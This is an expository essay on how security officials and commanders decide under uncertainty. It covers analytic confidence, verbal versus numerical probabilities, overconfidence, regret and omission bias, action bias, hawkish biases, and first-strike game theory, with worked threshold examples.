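In a 1999 paper, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred vague messages from two sources that agreed to precise messages from two that contradicted each other, even when the messages were equally informative overall. He called this *conflict aversion*. People also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. This is understandable, since two careful experts can both be vague about a hard question, but a contradiction suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake.

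In a 2007 survey by Laure Cabantous, 78 French actuaries set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known, and higher ones still when the ambiguity came from disagreement between experts. But in a 2011 study by Cabantous and colleagues, American insurers tended to charge more for disagreement than for imprecise estimates when pricing flood and hurricane cover, and less when pricing house fire cover. One possible reason is that fires are common enough for good records to exist, so insurers might wonder why the experts could not be more precise.

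Security officials also react to disagreement among analysts, and Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* separates that reaction from others. Intelligence reports often attach a level of "confidence" to a judgement as well as a probability. The two are different, since an analyst can be nearly certain of something on thin evidence, or give a 50% chance after exhaustive research. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" conflates how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further work.

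Researchers gave 223 officials at the US National War College three scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. They varied the probability in each scenario by 15 percentage points, for example from 60% to 75% that the hostages were in a particular compound. They also separately varied three parts of confidence, which were the reliability of the evidence, the amount of disagreement and how likely the estimate was to change. The officials rated possible responses on seven-point scales. They supported action more when the probability was higher, when there was less disagreement and when the estimate was less likely to change. The effect of more reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance.

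Their willingness to delay and gather more information depended on disagreement and on the prospect of learning more:

| | Estimate could change with more work | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts disagree substantially** | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| **Analysts disagree little** | 5.19 | 4.31 |

If more work could change the estimate, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. If more work probably wouldn't change it, disagreement still raised support for delay by 0.70 points. That increase is harder to justify as a way to reduce expected losses, because waiting has downsides and would be unlikely to settle the dispute. The officials may have been thinking about how the decision would look, since disagreement also made them expect more political trouble from acting.

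Two real decisions show the difference between probability and confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so Hayden could offer the judgement only with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush decided against a strike because the policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States lost little by continuing to watch it. (Israel bombed it later that year.)

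The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell said that the counterterrorism officers had had recent successes, whereas he had seen the intelligence on Iraqi weapons proved wrong. Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010. By the following spring, the agency had run out of useful ways to collect it, and delay risked alerting the people in the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed by the time Obama ordered the raid.

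### Words against numbers

Analysts can avoid some of these arguments by never giving a number. A 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency says the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate warned that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The worry is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, so decision makers will act too readily. Ambiguity aversion gives this worry some support, because people who dislike unknown odds should find a bold plan more attractive once someone states its odds as a percentage.

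Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the effects of verbal and numerical probabilities on officials and on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Respondents read about a proposal for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or support for local forces fighting insurgents. Half saw the chances in words such as "likely" and half saw percentages. All respondents then rated their support for the proposal and for waiting, on seven-point scales.

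Both the officials and the online respondents supported action less when they saw numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who read only a middling version of the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the online respondents, support for action was 0.45 points lower with numbers, on average across all the scenarios.

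In the main group of 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, numbers lowered support for action by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The one clear fall, of 0.92 points, came in the same middling hostage scenario. Two groups of officials therefore supported action less when given numbers in that scenario, but there is no good evidence that they did so for drone strikes or military aid.

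The wording of the scenario may explain part of the effect. The verbal version said the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, while the numerical version put the chance at 35%. People usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to a review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their analysis. Respondents saw a scale showing where each term belonged, but anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning would have pictured a safer raid than the numerical version described. Numbers also let people combine the chances. With a 65% chance that the hostages were there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were, the raid had only a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" suggest better odds than that. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials were weighing the risks more carefully or were biased against acting on numbers.

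People did have trouble with numbers when they had to supply them. In another experiment, the main group of officials and a separate group of online respondents judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Some answered in percentages and others picked from seven verbal terms. The researchers scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to a true statement scores 0.0625, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

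Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, though other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to as little as 6%. Those using percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those using words. This excess certainty accounted for the difference in scores. Most of the gap came from weak performers. Among officials who scored better than the median, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

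### Overconfident estimates

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements in surveys at four defence colleges. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

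The participants' average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but they were too certain, which cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

Overconfidence matters more to the commander than a small dislike of ambiguity. If an officer who is as overconfident as the people in these surveys says there is a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile, the real chance is about 57%. That is just below the 58% threshold for firing, even though the officer's estimate seems to clearly justify it.

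The wording of a question can also change the answer. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. People find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false. An officer asked whether the vehicle is hostile might say 60%, while an equally informed colleague asked whether it is harmless might say 50%. The colleague's answer implies a 50% chance of a threat, so only the first officer's estimate is above the threshold.

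Officials were still overconfident when they expressed probabilities in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Friedman reports that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to the main findings. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 14% gap unless the bias exists in both formats and differs only in size.

These were quick answers to a survey, and official assessments may be better. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were *underconfident*, perhaps because internal review had overcorrected their first instincts. A commander may therefore need to treat a finished intelligence report differently from a colleague's opinion in the operations room.

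Friedman also tested brief training. Before the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading a page explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the page, and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. The trained group still did worse than someone answering 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the effect lasts.

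Friedman advises treating a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. This advice fits the survey, where 32% of the statements that officials rated at 10% turned out to be true. It would be bad advice for a sensor with a known record. In the vehicle example, the chance of a real threat after one alarm is 15%, and a commander who raised the estimate to 40% out of humility would be ignoring the base rate.

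## Regret, blame and the pull toward acting or waiting

People facing a threat often think about how they will feel, and how others will judge them, if their decision turns out badly. *Anticipated regret*, the regret a person expects to feel after a bad outcome, can push a commander toward firing or toward waiting, depending largely on which mistake would be harder to live with.

### How regret moves the threshold

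Minimax regret is calculated from differences between payoffs, without regard to probability. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories that treat regret as a feeling and account for how likely it is. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, starts from the observation that people may discover afterwards that another option would have been better, and may give up some money to avoid that discovery. Loomes and Sugden also included *rejoicing*, the pleasure of finding that the rejected option would have been worse.

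For two options, a and b, their rule can be written in terms of losses:

choose a over b if Σ p(s) × Q(L(b, s) − L(a, s)) > 0

The difference inside the brackets is how much better a turns out than b in state s. The function Q gives the weight of that difference once regret and rejoicing are included, and a difference of the same size in b's favour counts equally against a. If Q(x) = x, the rule is the same as comparing expected losses.

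In the vehicle example, firing is better by 50 if the threat is real, and waiting is better by 70 if it is not. The commander therefore fires when p × Q(50) is greater than (1 − p) × Q(70), which makes the action threshold Q(70)/(Q(70) + Q(50)).

| How the shortfall counts | Weight of a miss | Weight of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 50 | 70 | 58% |
| As its square | 2,500 | 4,900 | 66% |
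| In proportion, but a miss counts double | 100 | 70 | 41% |
| In proportion, but a false alarm counts double | 50 | 140 | 74% |

Squaring the shortfalls raises the threshold for firing because it exaggerates the larger one, which here comes from a false alarm. A commander who puts the chance of an attack at 62% would fire if shortfalls counted in proportion to their size, but would wait if they were squared. A commander who puts the chance at 50% would normally wait, but would fire if a miss felt twice as bad.

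The last two rows go beyond Loomes and Sugden's original theory, in which Q depends only on the size of the shortfall. Under that theory, a commander regrets a shortfall of 50 equally whether it came from firing or from waiting. Much of the later research is about whether real people regret the two equally.

In *The use of crying over spilled milk*, Zeelenberg (1999) argues that it can be rational to consider anticipated regret if people predict it accurately, because feeling regret makes them worse off. However, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in 2004 that people tended to expect more regret than they later felt. Zeelenberg also describes shoppers who, after thinking about possible regret, were more likely to choose an expensive, well-known brand over a cheaper one. Those shoppers were spending their own money, but when a commander fires early to avoid regret, the people in the vehicle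 suffer the consequences.

### What a person expects to find out

Regret depends on knowing, or at least imagining, what the other option would have brought. Bell's 1983 sequel, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, discusses cases where nobody ever learns how the rejected option would have turned out.

Zeelenberg and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments in 1996. They offered people two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Everyone knew they would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also knew they would learn the safer gamble's result whatever they did, and they mostly chose the safer one. Others knew they would always learn the riskier gamble's result, and they chose the riskier one more often. In both groups, people could avoid an unwelcome comparison by choosing the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, so the same fear of regret made some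 people more careful and others less.

A commander who fires on a vehicle can usually examine the wreck, and one who waits soon sees whether the vehicle attacks. But an official who detains a suspect may never learn that the arrest was a false alarm, because a suspect who was planning nothing can't prove it while detained. The official will find out, however, if a suspect they release carries out an attack.

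Suppose the commander counts each shortfall once as a loss and again, at the same size, as regret. If the truth always comes out, the threshold stays at 58%, because both weights double. If false alarms never come to light, the commander doesn't regret them. A false alarm then counts for 70 and a miss for 100, and the threshold falls to 41%, the same as when a miss feels twice as bad. Hidden misses raise the threshold. A border officer who admits someone who commits a crime years later in another country may never hear of it, so the officer has less reason to fear regretting the decision to wait.

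### Blame for causing harm

*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but might kill some. Anyone who wanted only to keep a child alive should accept the vaccine as long as it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people would accept it only if its death rate was much lower than that.

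In the same study, people were more reluctant to vaccinate when all the deaths from the vaccine would occur in a particular risk group and no test could show whether the child belonged to it, even though the overall chance of death was the same. A similar unknown risk group for the flu did not affect their reluctance. This suggests that doubts about the consequences of firing would influence the commander more than equal doubts about the consequences of not firing.

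The classic evidence on moral judgement comes from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows which ingredient will make him ill. In one version, he recommends a dish that contains it. In another, the opponent orders the dish unprompted and the player says nothing. The intention and the outcome are the same, but people often judged the recommendation to be worse. Those who did tended to say that the silent player had not caused the illness.

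*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. People may therefore be more ready to condemn a commander for acting on a false alarm than to hold back themselves in the same position. However, a commander who expects to be condemned for acting has a reason to wait.

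Blame and regret do not always go together. When Feldman, Jamison and Yay repeated the tennis experiment with 313 people, participants again thought it more immoral to cause the illness than to allow it. But they expected the player to feel more regret if he had stayed silent. Regret may also change with time. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported in 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short run and their inactions more in the long run. A later replication found this pattern in three studies, with weaker effects, but not in a fourth. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* records the replication as mixed.

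It is debatable how much of this is a mistake. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the questioning method in the vaccination studies had exaggerated the bias, and they found little sign of it with other methods. Many moral traditions also hold that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. A commander who agrees can include that difference in the losses, and the 70 for a false alarm in the vehicle example may already include it. Adding a further penalty for acting would then be a mistake, because it would raise the threshold twice for the same reason.

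### Commanders who cannot commit

Some people wait without deciding that waiting is best. In *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents*, Power and Alison (2019) describe people who want to act but expect every option to have bad consequences. They keep going back and forth between assessing the situation, thinking of options and comparing them until the chance to act has gone. To an observer, this *decision inertia* looks the same as deliberate restraint.

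In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues observed this inertia in a two-day simulation of a sudden disaster, with 194 participants from 14 agencies, including police, fire, ambulance and military. Communication between agencies fell when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a shared goal. The teams turned inward and looked for information they did not need. In the threshold model, this is like ordering tests that could not change the decision.

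*Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (Power and Alison, 2017) suggests that continuing to think about what might go wrong, after it has stopped being useful, helps sustain inertia. The study draws on interviews with 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders about difficult incidents from their own careers. *Conflict* (Shortland, Alison and Moran, 2019) describes a similar problem in war, drawing on interviews with soldiers about choices between bad options.

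Anticipated regret is a plausible cause of inertia, since Zeelenberg notes that people may put off a decision to avoid making the wrong one. But interviews depend on memory, and people describing a delay already know how it ended. Neither interviews nor a single exercise can show how common inertia is, or how often the extra time would have prevented a false alarm.

### Goalkeepers, coaches and the pull toward acting

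The opposite error is *action bias*, which means acting when waiting would do at least as well. The best-known evidence comes from penalty kicks in football. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side or stay in the centre before seeing where it is going. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships.

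| Goalkeeper's choice | Number of kicks | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 141 | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 33.3% |
| Jump right | 127 | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6.3% of the kicks, although that seemed to be the best choice. Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this by *norm theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, a bad outcome feels worse when it follows an unusual action, because it is easier to imagine having done the usual thing. Goalkeepers usually jump, so by this account they feel worse about letting in a goal if they stayed in the centre.

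A survey of 32 professional goalkeepers in Israel gave this explanation some support. Twenty-five regarded jumping as more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence on regret was weaker, because 15 gave conceding a goal the worst possible rating whether they jumped or stayed. Another 15 rated the two choices differently, and 11 of those said they would feel worse after staying.

The claim that goalkeepers are making a mistake is harder to defend. The 33.3% save rate for staying in the centre comes from six saves in 18 attempts. Ten of those 18 kicks (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks, so the goalkeepers who stayed had either been lucky or read the kicker well. If a goalkeeper had stayed for every kick and still saved six in ten central kicks, they would have saved about 17% of all kicks, compared with about 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping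 right. Staying in the centre still gives the highest save rate, but its lead falls from 19 percentage points to about 5, and the estimate depends on ten kicks.

Bar-Eli and colleagues also acknowledge that kickers would aim at the sides if goalkeepers began to stay in the centre. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyses their data, adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, and rejects their conclusions altogether.

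Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, provide a more direct test of norm theory, because they changed what counted as normal. Students read about two football coaches whose teams had both just lost a match. One coach had brought in three new players, and the other had kept the same team. The students said which coach would feel more regret. The researchers varied only the result of each team's previous match, and these are the combined answers from three experiments:

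| Result of the previous match | More regret for changing the team | More regret for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Both teams lost | 31% | 69% |

When students had no information about earlier results, most expected more regret from acting, as earlier studies had found. After a defeat, most expected more regret from not acting, and their judgements of responsibility also changed. They rated the responsibility of the coach who kept the same team at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the coach who changed it. These differences in responsibility statistically accounted for the effect on regret.

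The type of defeat also mattered. In another experiment, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing after losing to a team of the same standard. When the earlier loss was to professionals, which revealed little about an amateur side, the students split almost evenly, 27 to 23. They seem to have considered whether the defeat gave the coach a reason to change something.

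The participants judged imaginary coaches, with no lives at stake. If the pattern carries over to security, an official who has recently missed an attack would fear another miss more than a false alarm. That fear is reasonable if the attack revealed a weakness in the defences. If it was a kind of attack that nobody could have detected in advance, it has little bearing on whether to act on the next warning.

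Acting can also be attractive for its own sake. Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser's *Action bias and environmental decisions* (2000) used surveys about hypothetical environmental choices to argue that people like to be the cause of an improvement. Patt and Zeckhauser attribute this to a taste for action that usually serves people well, but that they carry into situations where the usual reasons for it are missing. A government that has just suffered an attack might similarly prefer a visible raid to quieter work that would save as many lives.

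### When frequent false alarms are worth having

A high rate of false alarms does not prove an action bias, because missing a real threat can do more harm than responding to a false one. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the *smoke-detector principle*. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that stayed silent during a fire would be far worse. He argues that natural selection set defences such as fear and vomiting in the same way, so a well-designed defence will often respond when there is no threat. In 2000 Martie Haselton and David Buss made a related argument about judgement, *error management theory*. If one kind of error harmed human ancestors more than the other over a long period, evolution should have favoured minds that lean toward the less harmful error.

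In the vehicle example, the sensor sounds for 90 attackers and 495 harmless vehicles. If the commander fires on all 585, the total loss comes from hitting the harmless vehicles, and if he or she fires on none, it comes from letting the attackers through.

| Loss from a miss | Fire on every alarm | Wait on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (ordinary base) | 39,150 | 9,000 |
| 680 (base with an ammunition store) | 39,150 | 61,200 |

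The commander should ignore a single alarm at the ordinary base but, when the base has the ammunition store, should fire on the vehicle, although it will be harmless 85% of the time. An investigator who looked only at the harmless vehicles destroyed might conclude that the commander was reckless, even though waiting would have led to greater losses.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in a 2010 critique of error management theory that the argument doesn't require anyone to overestimate the danger. Someone who judges the danger accurately but has a low threshold for acting will produce all the useful false alarms. An official who lowers the threshold because a miss would be terrible, and then inflates the probability for the same reason, counts the harm of a miss twice.

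The harm done by a false alarm also matters. Noise from a smoke detector is worth tolerating to avoid a fire. In the vehicle example, a false alarm kills innocent people, and the conclusion depends on the ammunition store being valuable enough to outweigh those deaths. An instinct that evolved when a false alarm usually meant running away for no reason is no guide to how many such deaths to accept.

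### Do common biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in 2007 that the biases psychologists have discovered mostly push leaders to be more *hawkish*, meaning more suspicious of an adversary and readier to use force. They extended the argument in a 2009 chapter, "Hawkish Biases". These biases include overconfidence and *reactive devaluation*, in which people value an offer less because an adversary made it.

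According to Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the chapter's evidence on overconfidence comes partly from a wargame experiment by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006). Participants, mostly from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, predicted how they would rank against the other players, then played six rounds in which they could choose to attack. They expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

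Kahneman and Renshon do not claim that hawks are always wrong, since an adversary may be as hostile as hawks believe. Other biases, including omission bias, favor restraint, and counting the biases on each side does not show their combined effect. Some biases can favor either side. For example, people tend to take risks to avoid a certain loss. A leader who is losing a war may therefore make the hawkish choice and fight on instead of accepting defeat. But a commander who fires at the vehicle is sure to lose at least 50, while one who waits may lose nothing. Near the threshold, the same taste for risk would make this commander wait.

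Leaders rarely decide alone, so critics have also asked whether discussion cancels out individual biases. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne ran three large experiments on groups in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They tested reactive devaluation, risk-taking to avoid losses, and the *intentionality bias*, the tendency to see others' actions as deliberate. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Giving one member the final say made little difference, and more diverse groups did no better. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making". An experiment cannot reproduce the expertise or rivalries of a cabinet, but these results mean that anyone who assumes a meeting will correct a president's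 biases needs evidence for it.

A group's membership may matter more than its structure. Kertzer (2022) presented joint work on 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The study used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,073 officials was. Conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. But presidents choose whom to invite, and a president already leaning toward force may invite hawks.

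### Role, norm, past outcomes and accountability

A person's role affects which errors other people will forgive. Jonathan Haidt and Baron found in 1996 that people drew less of a distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions when the person involved had a position of responsibility. A commander whose job is to guard the base fails in a duty by not stopping an attack, whereas a bystander only fails to help. Omission bias should therefore reduce blame for a commander's inaction less than for a bystander's. But some roles involve no duty to use force, and a negotiator or ceasefire monitor who opened fire would be abandoning the job.

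Roles also come with ideas of what is normal. Feldman's *What is normal?* distinguishes three: what a person has usually done, what others expect, and the social norm. These can conflict. If an officer who has always held fire joins a unit where everyone else shoots early, either choice will be unusual by some standard. Bar-Eli and colleagues point out that norms can also sustain themselves. If failing after an unusual choice feels worse, people will avoid that choice, and it will stay unusual. A unit that shoots early may therefore keep doing so even if the original reason has gone.

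One mistake can influence the next decision. In an experiment in *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997), people offered another player a share of some money and then learned how much less that player would have accepted. Those who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 too much, and they offered less in the next round, even with a different player. Morell's low estimate before the bin Laden raid, which he attributed to the mistakes over Iraqi weapons, fits the same pattern. A past false alarm should therefore make people more likely to hold back, just as a past miss makes them more likely to use force. Zeelenberg doubts that it is rational for old regrets to influence new decisions, but thinks they can be useful if people learn from them.

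Officials have to answer for some mistakes more than others. After a successful attack there is usually an inquiry into who missed the warning signs, while the wrongful detention of a harmless person may never attract attention. This gives officials reason to act on weak evidence. They have more reason to wait where every shooting leads to an investigation and most missed threats go unnoticed. An official who overrides a machine's warning may also be blamed for doing so. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him after the false alarm of 1983 for failing to keep the logbook properly.

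In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people who have to justify themselves to an audience tend to adopt its opinions if they know them. They think more even-handedly when they don't know what the audience wants, and when they expect to be judged on how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. For the commander, that would mean an inquiry into what the sensors had shown and which losses the commander had considered, whether or not the vehicle turned out to be hostile.

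## When the other side is deciding too

The vehicle approaching the base is either hostile or harmless, whatever the commander believes about it. But a rival state's leaders may attack only because they fear being attacked. The probability of an attack then depends partly on what each side expects the other to do, and a precaution against war can make war more likely.

### The first-strike game

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to shoot in self-defence, which is a reason to shoot first.

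Suppose two states, Blue and Red, must each choose whether to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. These are Blue's losses, and Red's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Red waits | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue waits** | 0 | 100 |
| **Blue strikes** | 40 | 70 |

The game has two stable equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If both wait, neither loses anything, while a side that struck alone would lose 40. If both strike, each loses 70, while a side that waited alone would lose 100.

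Call the probability that Red strikes q. Blue's expected loss is 40(1 − q) + 70q from striking and 100q from waiting. Striking is better when

40 + 30q < 100q

or q > 4/7, about 57%. This is close to the 58% threshold for the vehicle only because of the numbers chosen. The important difference is where the probability comes from. The commander could estimate it from records and sensors, but Blue has to imagine Red's leaders doing the same calculation about Blue.

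### How doubts spread

Such fears need not feed on each other, as Schelling shows in *The strategy of conflict* (1980). In his model, each state has a known chance of striking against its own interest, through madness or by mistake. The fear this creates either stays at its original level or makes war certain. If the chance is 20% for both states, Blue expects to lose 20 by waiting and 46 by striking, so it waits. Red does the same, and because each can see that the other has no reason to strike, their fear does not grow. If Red's chance is 80%, Blue expects to lose 80 by waiting and 64 by striking, so it strikes. Red can predict this, so it strikes deliberately as well.

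Fear does build up gradually in another of Schelling's models, where each side reacts nervously instead of calculating. Suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of shooting, and adds 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point it sees in the other side's chance. If x is the chance at which both sides settle, in percent, then x = 5 + 0.8x, so x is 25%.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that calculating leaders can also fall into a spiral if they don't know each other's motives. Their model is about acquiring weapons, but the argument carries over to the first-strike game. Suppose the 40 in the table is replaced by a loss c that each leader knows only for themselves, and the loss when both strike is c + 30. A leader then strikes if q is above c/70. If c is evenly spread from −1 to 60, fewer than 2% of possible leaders have a c below zero, which means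 they gain from an unprovoked attack and will always strike.

Those few give every leader a small reason to fear an attack. Leaders with costs just above zero will strike at a 1.6% chance of attack, which brings the share who strike to 3.5%. At that chance, some slightly more reluctant leaders strike too, and the share rises to 5.7%, then 8.2%. After ten more rounds of this reasoning, the share passes 57%, where a leader with the original cost of 40 would also strike, and further rounds bring in everyone else. No time has to pass, because each leader can work through all the rounds in advance.

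The spiral needs a supply of leaders with slightly higher costs at each step. If 2% of leaders gain from striking and all the others have costs between 30 and 50, nobody in the second group will strike unless the chance of attack is above 43%, so the share stays at 2%. Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement the *multiplier condition*. In their arms race, it guarantees that everyone arms:

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

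Here F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost of arming is c or less, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival.

Talking can stop this spiral, even though anyone can lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive leaders and the most peaceful ones both send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. The leaders in between care most about matching what the other side does, and a hostile message removes their uncertainty about what that will be. Two leaders who exchange friendly messages can then trust each other, provided that the most aggressive kind is rare enough, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk is no solution if the underlying problem is a faulty warning system. A sincere promise not to attack doesn't prevent false alarms. In Schelling's earlier model of that problem,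 each side knows that a false alarm could make the other attack, which makes each more likely to attack and adds to the other's fear.

Leaders may also hold back for fear of starting an arms race. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) repeats the same game over many periods and finds that this fear can keep the peace. It also finds that a larger share of committed pacifists makes cooperation less likely, because aggressive states expect less retaliation.

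### Laboratory tests of fear

In Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi's *Preemptive strike* (2013), two strangers each had a red button on a computer screen. Under the rules given in Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, both received the highest possible payment if neither pressed before time ran out. A player who pressed lost a little money, while the other player lost more and could no longer press. Nearly half the participants pressed when both players had a working button, but only one in 26 did when the other player could not press. Participants could have acted out of spite in either case, so the difference suggests that they pressed out of fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) confirmed this with 176 participants, who were no more likely to attack members of another group than members of their own.

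*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a longer game, in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who lost everything earned so far and most later income, and could not strike back. The study compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. It found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. According to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), this fear led up to 80% of participants to strike.

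People seldom attacked out of malice in either study, but the studies differ on how often fear alone made them attack. The rules may explain part of the difference, since the button game gave people one chance to attack and the longer game gave them many. But repetition can also reduce attacks, as Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

The 2019 experiment shows how much the rate depends on the situation. Students in Melbourne played for 13 rounds and could buy "rockets". A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim. If they had the same number, the strike destroyed both players' earnings. Striking cost money and earned nothing, so a player who cared only about money, and expected the other player to be the same, would never have bought a rocket or used one.

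| Condition | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Players could see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets were hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Rockets were visible and one player started half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, but players could also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

These figures count pairs, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. If half of all individuals were willing to strike, about three quarters of random pairs would include at least one of them. By that measure, only the third condition comes near the rate in the button game.

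The low attack rate when rockets were hidden is the result most relevant to intelligence, because it shows that better information about a rival's weakness made attacks more common. In 16 of the hidden-rocket pairs, one player had more rockets at some point and could have struck safely, but did not know it, and nobody attacked. When rockets were visible, someone gained a lead in 17 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of them.

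### What a more accurate warning does

Suppose Blue buys a machine that looks for signs that Red is preparing to attack. Before the machine reports anything, Blue puts the chance of an attack at 20%. A poor machine sounds an alarm for 60% of real preparations and 40% of harmless activity, so an alarm raises Blue's estimate only to 27%. So Blue waits whether or not the alarm sounds.

A better machine sounds an alarm for 90% of real preparations and 10% of harmless activity. An alarm now raises the chance that the preparations are real to 69%, so Blue strikes. Blue's expected loss falls from 20 to about 18, so Blue is right to use the machine. But in eight of every 100 crises, Blue attacks when Red was going to wait, which it never did with the poor machine.

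In a worse crisis, the same machine has the opposite effect. If Blue initially puts the chance of attack at 65%, it strikes unless new information lowers that estimate. When the better machine gives no warning, the estimate falls to 17% and Blue waits. The machine therefore prevents a war in nine out of ten cases where Red had no plan to attack.

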